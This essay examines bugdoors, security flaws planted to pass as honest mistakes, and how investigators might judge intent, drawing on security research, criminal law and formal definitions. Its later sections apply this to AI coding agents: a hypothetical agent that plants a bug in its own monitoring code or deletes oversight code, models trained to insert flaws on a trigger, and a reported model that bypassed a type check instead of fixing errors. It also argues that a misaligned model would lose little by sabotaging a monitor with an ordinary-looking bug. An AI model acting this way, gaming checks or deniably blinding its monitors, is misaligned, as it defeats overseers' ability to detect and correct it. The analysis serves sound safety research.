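# Bugdoors and the problem of proving that a flaw was deliberate

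## What a bugdoor is and what makes it deniable

A bugdoor (from "bug" and "backdoor") is a security flaw that someone planted in a program on purpose and made to look like an honest mistake. Programmers often make the same kinds of mistakes by accident, so the person who planted the flaw can claim to have done the same, and an investigator who finds it may have no way to tell whether it was deliberate. The problem is old in computer security and cryptography, and it has recently come up again for AI models that write software.

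Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, start from an imagined case of the newer kind. An AI company runs a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to write and change software over many steps. Somebody catches the agent putting a bug into critical code that monitors its actions. The agent appears to be scheming against the people who oversee it, but language models often do strange things, and this one may have been confused or made an error.

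The bug shows that the monitoring has a hole and that the agent made it, but not why. The company needs to know the reason before it can choose a remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later essay on the same problem, discusses a similar case in which a model deletes the oversight code. If the model was only trying to make the program respond faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

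### Vulnerability, exploit, backdoor, bugdoor

News coverage often confuses vulnerabilities, exploits and backdoors. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its security rules forbid. The term covers both accidental and deliberate flaws, though most are accidental. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A *backdoor* is a way around a system's security that someone added deliberately and hid from its users.

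By that definition, a weakness in plain view is not a backdoor, even if someone put it there to exploit it. IBM first designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher of the 1970s, with 64-bit keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted 48 bits, and they compromised on 56. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a weakening but not a surreptitious one, because everybody who used the cipher could see how long the keys were.

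A *bugdoor* is a backdoor in the form of a vulnerability that could pass for an honest mistake, though definitions vary slightly. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) define it as a backdoor that someone can plausibly argue was a genuine bug. They found it unclear who coined the word and when, but cite a 2014 analysis of the software in embedded devices as an early source. GitHub's report *Securing the world's software* (2021) describes bugdoors as backdoors that "disguise themselves as conveniently exploitable yet hard-to-spot bugs", and contrasts them with backdoors that add openly malicious behaviour.

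The two definitions sound alike but describe different properties. Being hard to spot helps the planter until someone finds the flaw, while *deniability* helps afterwards. Deniability is the degree to which the available evidence fits an honest mistake as well as a deliberate act. A flaw can have either property without the other. For example, a secret password buried in a compiled program may go unnoticed for years and still be impossible to explain away once someone finds it.

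*Not Every Huawei Flaw Is a Backdoor* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank New America, uses "bugdoor" in a third sense. It reserves the word for an accidental coding flaw that the vendor or a third party later found and left in place so that someone could exploit it. An investigator who traced the faulty line to its author would find an honest mistake. The wrongdoing would be that somebody later knew about the flaw and kept quiet, so the investigator would need to search bug reports and internal messages more than code.

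New America was writing after a British testing centre reported serious and systematic defects in the software of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. Some commentators took the defects for backdoors. The article distinguishes three possibilities: Huawei was enabling espionage if it built backdoors for Chinese intelligence, complicit if it left known flaws open, and apathetic if it was merely bad at writing software. New America found no public evidence for either of the first two, and judged that telling left-in flaws from common ones was nearly impossible without good human sources between the company and the government. The distinction is useful, but the second case is better called a known flaw left in place, so that "bugdoor" still means a flaw that a person or a model deliberately put there.

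GitHub drew a random sample of 521 advisories, the public notices that announce vulnerabilities, and found that 17% of them concerned explicitly malicious behaviour such as backdoor attempts. A successful bugdoor would be among the rest, recorded as a mistake. Counts of known backdoors are therefore little help in estimating how many bugdoors exist.

### Thomas and Francillon's framework

The most careful attempt to define these words in a way an analyst can apply is Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* (2018). *Backdoors* models a system as a finite state machine, which is a list of the situations the system can be in and a rule for moving between them. Formally, the machine is a quintuple θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of states, i is the starting state, F is the set of possible end states, and Σ is the set of conditions that can make the system move. The function δ: S × Σ → S gives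 the next state for each current state and condition. For the login page of a home router, S might contain "waiting", "checking the password", "logged in" and "refused", and δ should lead from "checking the password" to "logged in" only when the password is right.

They model one system as four such machines, because four parties look at it. The *developer's* machine is the system as the person who built it understands it. The *actual* machine describes what the finished program does. The *expected* machine is what the user believes they have bought. The *reverse-engineered* machine starts as a copy of the expected machine, and an analyst then corrects it by reading the compiled code, running the program in a debugger, and adding each state and transition they find.

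Any security flaw produces a mismatch between the machine the user expects and the actual one. The user thought that only the right password led to "logged in", but something else does too. To tell a backdoor from an accident, the user would have to compare the actual machine with the one the developer had in mind, which they cannot do. If the developer's machine included the extra path, the developer knew about it.

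Thomas and Francillon break a backdoor into four parts, which they consider the minimum it needs to work. The *input source* is where the activating signal comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The *trigger* is the condition the signal has to satisfy. The *payload* is whatever then takes the system into the *privileged state*, in which the intruder has access that the rules deny them. In one of their examples, a D-Link router, the input source is the network, and the trigger is a check of whether the name given by the visitor's browser matches a fixed string. The payload is a single step that skips the password check, and the privileged state is a normal logged-in session.

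They use these four parts to define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by opening access to privileged functions or information. An analyst must be able to decompose the construct into the four parts, and it must be present, wholly or partly, in the developer's machine and the actual machine but not in the expected one. The definition includes "partly" to cover bugdoors, because a developer who plants a memory error knows that the error is there but doesn't have every possible attack in mind.

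To classify real cases, Thomas and Francillon also distinguish between explicit and non-explicit transitions. A transition is *explicit* if it is written into the program, so an analyst can find it by reading the program. It is *non-explicit* if it isn't written into the program and arises only when someone supplies an input that breaks the program. They derive three classes from this distinction and add ordinary administrator access for comparison.

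| Class | Step from trigger to payload | In the developer's machine? | In the actual machine? | In the expected machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Non-explicit, but there is a non-technical argument for intent | Nobody can tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | Non-explicit, and no evidence of any kind suggests intent | No | Yes | No |
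| Ordinary privileged access | Part of the design | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hard-coded password is the clearest example of the first row. Wysopal and Eng's *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* describes one in Borland's database program Interbase. Each time the program started, it added a user named "politically", with the password "correct", to its own table of accounts. The account remained for seven years, until Borland released the source code and outsiders could read it. A typing mistake could not have created a working account whose name and password form a phrase, so whoever wrote the code meant to let that user in.

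A buffer overflow belongs to the other two rows. The program sets aside room for, say, 80 characters and copies in whatever the user sends without checking the length. A longer input spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can make the program carry out steps that its author never wrote. The attacker thus creates a path from the password prompt to the intruder's goal that isn't in the code. Honest programmers have often written the same faulty line. It is a backdoor if somebody put it there deliberately, and otherwise the same line is a vulnerability for which an exploit happens to exist.

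A program can also combine a deniable flaw with code that is clearly deliberate. Thomas and Francillon sketch a program that checks for one particular username and sends only that user to a faulty password routine, while everyone else gets a sound one. The faulty routine alone could be a mistake, but the username check could not, so the combination is much less deniable, if it is deniable at all.

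### Eleven cases, none of them deniable

Thomas and Francillon applied this framework to eleven real backdoors, all from network hardware (routers, cameras, video recorders and one storage drive). Every one had an explicit trigger and payload, and by their definitions none was deniable. They conclude that the implementers should be held responsible. Some of the backdoors were barely disguised. The string that opened the D-Link router, read backwards, contains the words "edit by 04882 joel backdoor".

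Deniable backdoors may be more common than these eleven cases suggest. People had already recognised all eleven as backdoors, and an explicit trigger is a large part of what makes a backdoor recognisable. If someone had discovered a backdoor that looked like a bug, it would most likely have been recorded as a vulnerability and left out of the table. Thomas and Francillon complain of a lack of real samples of the more complex kind. They had to take their deniable example from the research literature, where Andriesse and Bos had built one into the web server Nginx as a demonstration.

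An explicit construct is not deniable in the sense that someone clearly meant to write the code, but it doesn't establish what they meant it for. Wysopal and Eng note that appliance makers often build in backdoor access for customer support, and Thomas and Francillon report that many manufacturers describe theirs as leftover debugging functions. Other manufacturers had shipped a supplier's software without knowing what was in it, so the company selling the device had not intended the access, though someone else had.

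The storage drive, a Western Digital My Cloud, is a harder case for the definition. It treated a visitor as an administrator if a cookie in the visitor's own browser set "isAdmin" to 1. The step from trigger to privileged state is explicit, so it counts as an intentional backdoor under the framework. Yet a careless programmer who assumed that only the drive would ever set that value could have written the same check in good faith. The developer's machine includes the paths the developer wrote but not the developer's beliefs about who could use them, and whether the developer was honest may depend entirely on those beliefs.

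### Whether a planted bug looks different from an accident

Thomas and Francillon claim that, from a purely technical perspective, a deniable backdoor is indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability. This is almost trivially true of a bare buffer overflow, because no tool that reads only the program can return different answers for two identical programs. Wysopal and Eng had reached a similar view on practical grounds. They wrote that nobody can determine the intent of all application logic, and that automated searches for backdoors need human review and will raise many false alarms.

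Thomas and Francillon use "purely technical" in a narrow sense. They list several checks an analyst can make when a flaw looks like a bug. If a project logs every change, the log records when the flaw appeared and which account introduced it, as it did for the 2003 attempt to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel. If there is no log, the analyst can compare successive versions of the program and ask whether the change had a legitimate purpose. Code that only raises a user's privileges, and that no normal run of the program reaches, is also a sign of intent. These findings are technical in the ordinary sense, but Thomas and Francillon set them aside because each ultimately requires human judgement and none is concrete proof.

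A change with no discernible purpose doesn't prove that a flaw was deliberate, since someone fixing a printer driver could conceivably make one too. But a saboteur is more likely to make one, so the change still helps distinguish a bugdoor from an accidental bug. The claim that the two are indistinguishable therefore holds for a single snapshot of the faulty code, read by itself, and weakens as the analyst gets access to more material.

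Their own Nginx example supports this. Its trigger is a bug in which the program uses a variable before giving it a value, so they class the backdoor as deniable. But the payload consists of instruction fragments scattered through the compiled program in a way that makes sense only as a hidden attack, and they concede that anyone who found it could argue that it was intentional. The same program therefore looks accidental to an analyst who has found only the bug and deliberate to one who has also found the fragments.

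The definitions also mix the evidence of intent with what actually happened. A bug-shaped flaw is classed as a "deniable backdoor" or an "accidental vulnerability" according to whether anybody has evidence of intent, yet the second label also asserts that the flaw was absent from the developer's machine, which is a claim about what happened. A bugdoor that left no trace of its purpose would therefore be classed as an accident, while an innocent programmer's mistake might be classed as a deniable backdoor because the programmer has suspicious friends. It seems better to read the two classes as descriptions of the evidence at a given time, and to treat what actually happened as a separate question. New America makes the same point about Huawei, that a failure to find evidence of intent does not mean there was no intent, or no evidence to be found.

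### Degrees of deniability

If the classes describe evidence, there is no reason to have only three. Schneier and colleagues treat deniability as a matter of degree. They rate weaknesses in cryptographic systems as low, medium or high on ten properties, grouped under secrecy, utility and scope, where high is good for the saboteur. They admit that the ratings are subjective. The three secrecy properties are undetectability, lack of conspiracy and plausible deniability. *Undetectability* is how hard the weakness is to discover. *Lack of conspiracy* covers how few people had to know about it and how little effort it took to plant and maintain. *Plausible deniability* is the extent to which people could take the weakness for benign or unintentional after discovering it.

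The Debian case shows how deniable a flaw can be. In 2006 a maintainer of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, for the Debian family of operating systems removed some lines of code because his debugging tools had flagged them as probable bugs. Those lines supplied the randomness from which the library made secret keys. Only 15 bits of randomness remained, or 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all, and nobody noticed until May 2008. Schneier and colleagues believe that this was an accident, though they still call the maintainer a "saboteur", a word they use for a role regardless of intent. They would rate the flaw plausibly deniable even if it turned out to have been planned, because an honest engineer without training in cryptography could have made the same change.

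Lack of conspiracy and deniability are separate entries in the taxonomy, but they depend on each other. Each additional person who knows about a planted flaw may have written something down or may one day talk, and a single incriminating record or account can make the flaw hard to pass off as a mistake.

The closest thing to a practical standard for deniability comes from the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition founded in 2005 by Scott Craver, who teaches electrical engineering at Binghamton University. Entrants write a short C program that does a simple job but, under the right conditions, also does something malicious that a reader of the code should not notice. The contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) asked for software that sorts airline luggage and misroutes a bag when a check-in clerk types a certain kind of remark into the comment field. Short, readable programs scored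 higher because they leave less room to hide anything. Programs also scored higher if their misbehaviour, once discovered, was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake".

In their comments on the entries, the judges praised one runner-up for looking just amateurish enough that a person who found the bug would blame inexperience. The same lines would look suspicious coming from a specialist in secure software, so how deniable a flaw is depends partly on what people know about its author. A coding agent that writes careful code elsewhere seems to be in the specialist's position, but only if its skill is consistent, which is not safe to assume of a language model.

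Another entry was judged deniable for the programmer but not for the clerk. Although its flaw was of a common type, triggering it would have required the clerk to type a comment that looked conspicuously like an attack and would have stayed in the records for an auditor to find. The winning program avoided this. Its flaw was a missing comma in a list of swear words, and the comment that made a bag disappear was just "damn", which an irritated clerk might type without knowing the consequences. Deniability therefore has to cover both planting a bugdoor and using it. The planter and the user are often different people, which is why Schneier and colleagues distinguish the saboteur from the attacker.

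In *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity* (The Christian Science Monitor, August 2015), Craver gave a rough estimate that fewer than half of the entries would fool him if he inspected them in the real world. He said many were suspiciously long or convoluted for the job. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement, and Craver knew that every program he was judging was malicious, which a reviewer ordinarily would not. The estimate also covers only detection, and Craver might well catch a program and still be unable to show that its author had meant any harm.

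The contest's malicious code also has to pass only an *informal* code review. In 2015, the sponsor was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear disarmament, and the task was to fake the result of a warhead inspection. Its announcement of the winner, *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, described the contest in those terms and listed brevity, readability and plausible deniability among the criteria. The judges had the program and the author's own account of it. Real investigators might also have months of change history and the author's messages, and be able to question the author in person.

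The same buffer overflow can be highly deniable to the owner of a router, somewhat less so to an analyst who has ten successive versions of its software, and hardly at all to an intelligence service with a source inside the company. GitHub grants that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake, and says that investigators must therefore rely on additional indicators. When the code comes from a coding agent, there can be more of this evidence than usual, since the company may hold the full transcript of the work and may be able to put the model back into the same situation.

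A flaw's convenience to an attacker is not by itself evidence that it was deliberate. Craver's favourite example of a dangerous *unintentional* flaw is one that Harri Hursti found in Diebold voting machines in 2005. When reset, the machines checked that the total number of votes was zero, but not that each candidate had zero. Someone rigging an election could therefore start one candidate with 500 votes and another with minus 500, and the check would pass.

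High deniability is not a sign of innocence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a capable model with bad intentions would probably choose to act where it had plausible deniability, and the same is true of a capable person.

### What the planter pays for deniability

Bugs make good cover, but Aitel (2024) argues in *Bugdoor vs Backdoor* that attackers also build other kinds of backdoor because bugdoors make poor tools. He writes that bugdoors are easy to introduce and that he knows of no serious hacking group that has not experimented with them. He posted this to his security mailing list three days after the discovery of the XZ backdoor, elaborate code hidden in a compression tool that much of the Linux world uses.

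The first drawback of a bugdoor is that other people can use it. Other hackers can find the bug, as can fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and anyone with the skill to write an exploit can then use it. The second drawback is unreliability. No exploit that works by corrupting memory succeeds every time, and in Aitel's experience the failures come at the worst moment and in the worst place. The traffic needed to prepare the target's memory also tends to look abnormal, so defenders can learn to recognise it. Intelligence agencies would prefer a way in that only its owner can use, which they call NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Aitel says bugdoors are never NOBUS.

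A keyed backdoor can restrict who uses it. The one in XZ accepted only commands signed with a particular private key, and each signature was tied to the machine under attack. Other people could study the code and still not get in. Schneier and colleagues use the term *control* for how far the saboteur can limit who exploits a weakness, even after it becomes public. They rate the Debian flaw low on control because anyone could exploit it with a small table of possible keys.

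Thomas and Francillon's framework shows why a backdoor is harder to deny when it gives its maker more control. To admit one person and refuse all others, a program normally has to check for something that only that person has. This check is explicit code, and people don't write checks for undocumented secrets by accident. Thomas and Francillon note that a bug-based trigger gives its maker no control over how others will use it, but that the maker can regain some control by restricting what the payload can do. Andriesse and Bos did roughly this with Nginx, and their payload is the part that reveals the flaw was deliberate.

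The rule has at least one important exception, Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted. Its weakness lies in two published constants, which are points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose the points could have kept the number that relates them, and could use it to predict all of the generator's later output from a single block. Anyone else would have to solve a mathematical problem that is believed to be infeasible. Schneier and colleagues therefore credit Dual EC with a high degree of control. Yet the program contains no check for a secret, only two constants that somebody had to choose anyway, so the argument over intent is about how they were chosen and by whom. The allegation against the NSA is that it chose them. Cryptography allows this because a secret can be built into the mathematics, which isn't possible with an ordinary coding error.

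Aitel's account comes from experience, and he offers no data for it. His point about third parties holds for any bug, though it may take a while to matter, since GitHub found that vulnerabilities often go undetected for more than four years before disclosure. His point about unreliability concerns only memory corruption. Aitel's own list of possible bugdoors includes authentication that goes slightly wrong in certain circumstances, which could work every time, and the Debian flaw worked reliably for anyone with the table of keys.

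How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the flaw is for. Aitel is writing about states, which break into computers abroad, want to return unnoticed, and would rather not open the same machines to their rivals. In the imagined case of the coding agent, a hole in monitoring code works whenever the monitor fails to register something, so it requires no delicate exploit sent across a network. It would also make little difference to the agent if a stranger could exploit the hole. If that is right, a model that did mean to sabotage its monitor would lose very little by using an ordinary-looking bug, and would not need the keys and secret checks that make other backdoors so hard to pass off as accidents.

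## What it means for a person or a model to intend a flaw

Anyone who calls a flaw a bugdoor is making a claim about somebody's state of mind, but that claim can mean several things. A programmer might want strangers to get into the system, know that they will and not care, or suspect that they might and ship the code anyway. The same faulty line could come from any of these states of mind, and people might say in each case that the programmer did it on purpose. With an AI model, people also disagree about what its states of mind are, or whether it has any.

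Four cases make it easier to compare definitions. A vendor finds an accidental bug in its product and leaves it unfixed. A coding agent takes a shortcut to finish its task, knowing it leaves a security hole. A third party trains a model to insert flaws whenever a certain trigger appears in its instructions. A model writes insecure code only because its training data contained a lot of it.

### Degrees of culpability in criminal law

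The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four states of mind. A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is their "conscious object". They cause it *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They cause it *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

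Suppose a programmer leaves out the check on the length of a password. Under the Model Penal Code, she acts purposely if she wants an intruder to get in, and knowingly if she doesn't want it but is practically certain that it will happen. If she sees the danger and leaves the check out anyway, she is reckless. If the danger never occurs to her, though any competent programmer would have thought of it, she is at most negligent. In the Model Penal Code, "intentionally" means "purposely", so a programmer who is practically certain of the break-in but doesn't want it has not acted intentionally in this sense.

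The code also treats the mental state for each element of an offence separately. The programmer may leave out the check purposely, because it slows the program down, and still be only reckless about whether anyone will break in. The question "Was it deliberate?" can therefore have different answers for the missing check, the hole, and the break-in. A flaw is a bugdoor only if creating the hole was the programmer's purpose.

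People sometimes deliberately avoid confirming what they suspect. The code treats a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't exist. A vendor that suspects a hole and avoids opening the bug report may therefore know about the hole in the legal sense.

### A formal definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) begins with the idea that an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the action had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. The paper then shows that this test can fail when either of two outcomes would be reason enough to act. Suppose Louis wants Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb where they are having lunch. He would still have planted it if it could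 not affect Rufus, because it would kill Sibella, and vice versa. The test therefore implies that he intended neither death.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this work. In its informal definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

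The formal version uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. The model contains the agent's decision, the variables that the decision may affect, and the utilities the agent is trying to maximise. It also contains random background circumstances, and one complete assignment of these is a *setting*. A *policy* π is a rule that picks a decision from what the agent observes. An agent following π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

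1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and for each variable V in Y there is a set of settings w(V), such that e belongs to w(V) for every V in O.
2. There is an alternative policy π̂, from a reference set of policies the agent could have followed instead, such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ given Y as under π, in W).
3. Y and all the sets w(V) are minimal, meaning that no smaller choice satisfies the inequality.

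EU is the expected sum of the agent's utilities, and W is the collection of the sets w(V). The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility the agent would expect from π̂ if, in the chosen settings, each variable in Y took the value it would have had under π.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coding agent can write a login routine with or without a tedious security check. A working routine is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of writing the check subtracts 3, so the agent gets 10 without the check and 7 with it. To test whether it intended the hole left by omitting the check, assume the hole will be there whichever version it writes. The version with the check is still worth only 7, less than 10, so the inequality fails and the agent did not intend the hole. To test whether it intended to save effort, assume it saves the effort whichever version it writes. The version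 with the check is then worth 10, so the inequality holds and the agent intended to save effort.

A saboteur that doesn't mind the effort but values the hole at 5 gets 15 from the flawed version and 10 from the careful one. Guaranteeing the hole raises the careful version to 15, so the saboteur intended the hole. An agent with both motives gets 15 from the flawed version and 7 from the careful one. Guaranteeing the hole raises the 7 to 12, and guaranteeing the saved effort raises it to 10. Only guaranteeing both raises it to 15, so the smallest set Y that works contains both outcomes, and the agent intended both. The definition handles Louis and his two victims the same way.

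Since the model represents the agent's beliefs, an agent unaware that its code leaves a hole cannot have intended one. But the verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it hits a man on a side track, whose body will stop it. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, whoever diverts the trolley counts as intending the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, they count as intending the death too.

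The same trouble arises with an agent that deletes a monitoring check because the check is blocking its work. If "the check is gone" and "the monitor can't see" are separate variables, the agent intended only to remove the check, but if they are the same variable, it intended to blind the monitor. The mathematics doesn't settle which model is right. That seems to depend on whether the agent itself could think of the check being gone without thinking of the monitor being blind.

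### Misalignment and mistake

Researchers who investigate AI models mostly use a simpler distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines *misalignment* as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In a *mistake*, a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, but the system did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

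Mistakes and misalignment are separate categories because they call for different remedies. Testing and other standard safety engineering can prevent most mistakes, whereas a developer has to treat a misaligned system as an adversary. The distinction depends on knowledge rather than purpose, so an agent that knowingly leaves a hole is misaligned even if it has no use for the hole. There is no category between the two for a system that knows of a risk and takes it anyway, which the Penal Code would call reckless.

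Shah and colleagues also use "knowingly" very broadly, as they say in a footnote. It covers a model with a learned "instinctive" bias, a model whose training led it to believe honestly that some harmful action is good, and a model that makes no attempt to hide the harm it causes. In criminal law, someone who honestly believed that an action was harmless would have a defence to a charge of knowingly causing harm.

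*If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts the distinction but rewords it. It calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the *user's* intent and proceeded anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Elsewhere the essay describes misalignment as causing harm intentionally, which is a stricter standard if "intentionally" has its Penal Code meaning. Both differences affect the verdict in some of the four cases.

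### The definitions applied

The table gives the verdicts. The Penal Code's definition of "person" can include a corporation but was not written with AI models in mind, so the Code's terms apply to models only by analogy.

| Case | Penal Code | Ward and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake | Whose intent is at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor leaves an honest bug in place | Purpose, knowledge or recklessness, depending on its reasons | Intended only if the vendor wanted the hole | Neither, as no AI system acted | Whoever learned of the bug and decided not to fix it |
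| Agent takes a shortcut and leaves a hole | Knowledge | Not intended | Misalignment, if the agent knew that people would object | The agent's |
| Third party trains a model to insert flaws on a trigger | Purpose, for the third party | Intended by the third party; uncertain for the model | Depends on who counts as the developer | Mainly the third party's |
| Model copies insecure habits | At most recklessness or negligence, for the developer | Not intended | Mistake, unless a learned habit counts as knowledge | Mainly the developer's |

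The vendor's case depends on why the company did nothing once it knew of the bug. Under the Penal Code, a pure omission is punishable only if the law defining the offence says so or if another law imposes a duty to act. A vendor with no duty to repair its product might commit no offence by leaving the bug unfixed, although continuing to sell the product is arguably an action rather than an omission.

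An analyst applying the formal definition has to decide what to compare the vendor's inaction with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest "doing nothing" as a natural default, but the analyst needs another comparison when the agent did nothing. The obvious one is repairing the hole. If the hole would stay open even after a repair, a vendor that was keeping it open for an intelligence service would no longer have a reason to avoid the repair, but a vendor that was only saving its engineers' time still would.

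The definitions disagree most about the shortcut. The agent knew about the hole but did not want it, so it is misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, even though the formal definition implies that it did not intend the hole. The hole is not a bugdoor, since nobody put it there to let anyone in, but it isn't an innocent mistake either. A company that sorted all flaws into "planted" and "accidental" would have no category for it.

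*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real shortcut of this kind, though it left poor code and not a security hole. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese language model, had to add an automatic check for type errors (mismatched kinds of data) to a software library and commit its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning trace, the text it wrote for itself before acting, often contained remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

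The essay concludes that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, though it admits this could easily be wrong. Its main reason is that the model did not try to hide what it had done. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a misaligned system need not hide anything, so the lack of a cover-up is stronger evidence against scheming than against misalignment without scheming. The model may also not have thought it was doing wrong, since its reasoning included claims that its approach was more proper than the user's.

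In cases like this, people's intuitions about intent can depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely to make money. In one version he knows it will also harm the environment, in the other he knows it will help, and in both he says he doesn't care. As Knobe later summarised the results, 82% of those who read about the harm said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally.

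The chairman's knowledge and motives were the same in both versions, so under the formal definition he did not intend the effect in either. Under the Penal Code, he would be treated as having caused it knowingly. Knobe concludes that moral considerations help shape how people use the word "intentionally", and on that view the respondents weren't necessarily making an error. But an investigator who asks colleagues whether an agent "meant" to leave a hole may partly learn how bad they think the hole is. The investigator would do better to ask separately what the agent knew and what it was trying to achieve.

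With the triggered model, the third party's purpose is clear. The third party wants the flaw only when the trigger appears, but under the Penal Code a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Under the formal definition, the third party also intends the flaw, but only in settings where the trigger occurs.

It is less clear whether the *model* intends anything. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent in the video game CoinRun that was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues infer that the agent had never intended to get the coin. A triggered model looks similar if it writes its usual flaw even where an equally good hole already exists. It has a habit that serves somebody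 else's purpose. If it looked for another way in whenever a reviewer repaired its first flaw, there would be a better case for saying that it intended the hole.

Whether the same model counts as misaligned can depend on whether the definition refers to the developer's intent or the user's. If an outsider slipped poisoned examples into a company's training data, the flaws go against the intent of both. But if the outsider trained the model and offered it to the public, the outsider is the developer and intended the flaws. The model is then not misaligned under Shah and colleagues' definition, though the flaws still go against its users' intent. The essay's wording covers this case better, since the bugdoor harms the user.

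A model that copies insecure habits from programmers who made honest mistakes is making an honest mistake too, if it doesn't recognise the flaw. But it may be able to point out the same flaw when asked to review the code, and it is unclear whether it then "knew" about the flaw while writing. If every learned bias counts as knowledge, nearly all bad habits become misalignment. It seems more sensible to say the model knew only if there is some sign that it registered the problem at the time.

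The developer may still be to blame, because blame does not require intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an action's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, relative to an alternative, as δ × (N − c)/N. Here δ is how much the action raised the probability of the outcome compared with the alternative, or zero if the action lowered it. The extra cost of the alternative is c, or zero if the alternative costs less, and the larger N is, the less that cost counts as an excuse. If cleaning the training data would have cut the chance of a particular flaw from 40% to 10%, then δ for not cleaning it is 0.3. If the cleaning would have cost half of N, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.15.

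These probabilities need not be the ones the developer believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings should be judged by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. A developer who never checked how often its model writes insecure code is in a similar position. The Penal Code's definition of negligence uses the same idea.

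### Whether a model has motives

These definitions assume that words like "know" and "want" describe something in the agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out an objection, credited mostly to the researcher Jack Lindsey, that a language model may have no coherent, human-like motives. It might be "split-brained", with a belief present at one word of its output and absent at the next, or with one circuit driving a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. The assistant that users talk to is also a character produced by an underlying network, and some of what shapes the output may not belong to that character. If one part of a model registered a flaw and another part wrote it, there may be no answer to whether the model knew about the flaw.

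Behaviour does not reveal the process behind it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that "intention" is underspecified in research on AI models. They list four processes that could produce the same behaviour: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, applying a heuristic such as "finish the task" that training rewarded, and pursuing a genuine internal goal. Only the last resembles what people usually mean by a motive.

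Philosophers often ask for still more. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss criteria for intention derived from the work of Michael Bratman. Under these criteria, an intention functions to make the world match its content, can concern the distant future, and can be abstract enough to be fulfilled in several ways. It also involves commitment, so it resists reconsideration and must fit with the agent's other intentions, and it is a core element of planning. They report that the philosopher Williams found internal representations in language models that meet some but not all of these criteria.

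The essay defines a motive as a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. By this definition, if "avoids tedious work" predicts what a model does when it writes code, summarises documents and answers questions, then avoiding tedious work is one of its motives, even if the internal processes behind that behaviour are messy.

Friedman and Duede give a separate reason to look across contexts. A person can *believe* something or merely *accept* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for now. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Because both states can guide action and turn up in many subjects, Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods of reading a model's internal activity could tell them apart. An investigator would have to change the stakes and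 see whether the behaviour changes.

The reply works well for a company that needs to know what its model will do next, because a factor that predicts behaviour meets that need. It works less well for a single flaw, which by itself shows no pattern across contexts. It also doesn't settle which factor is right, since several may predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried.

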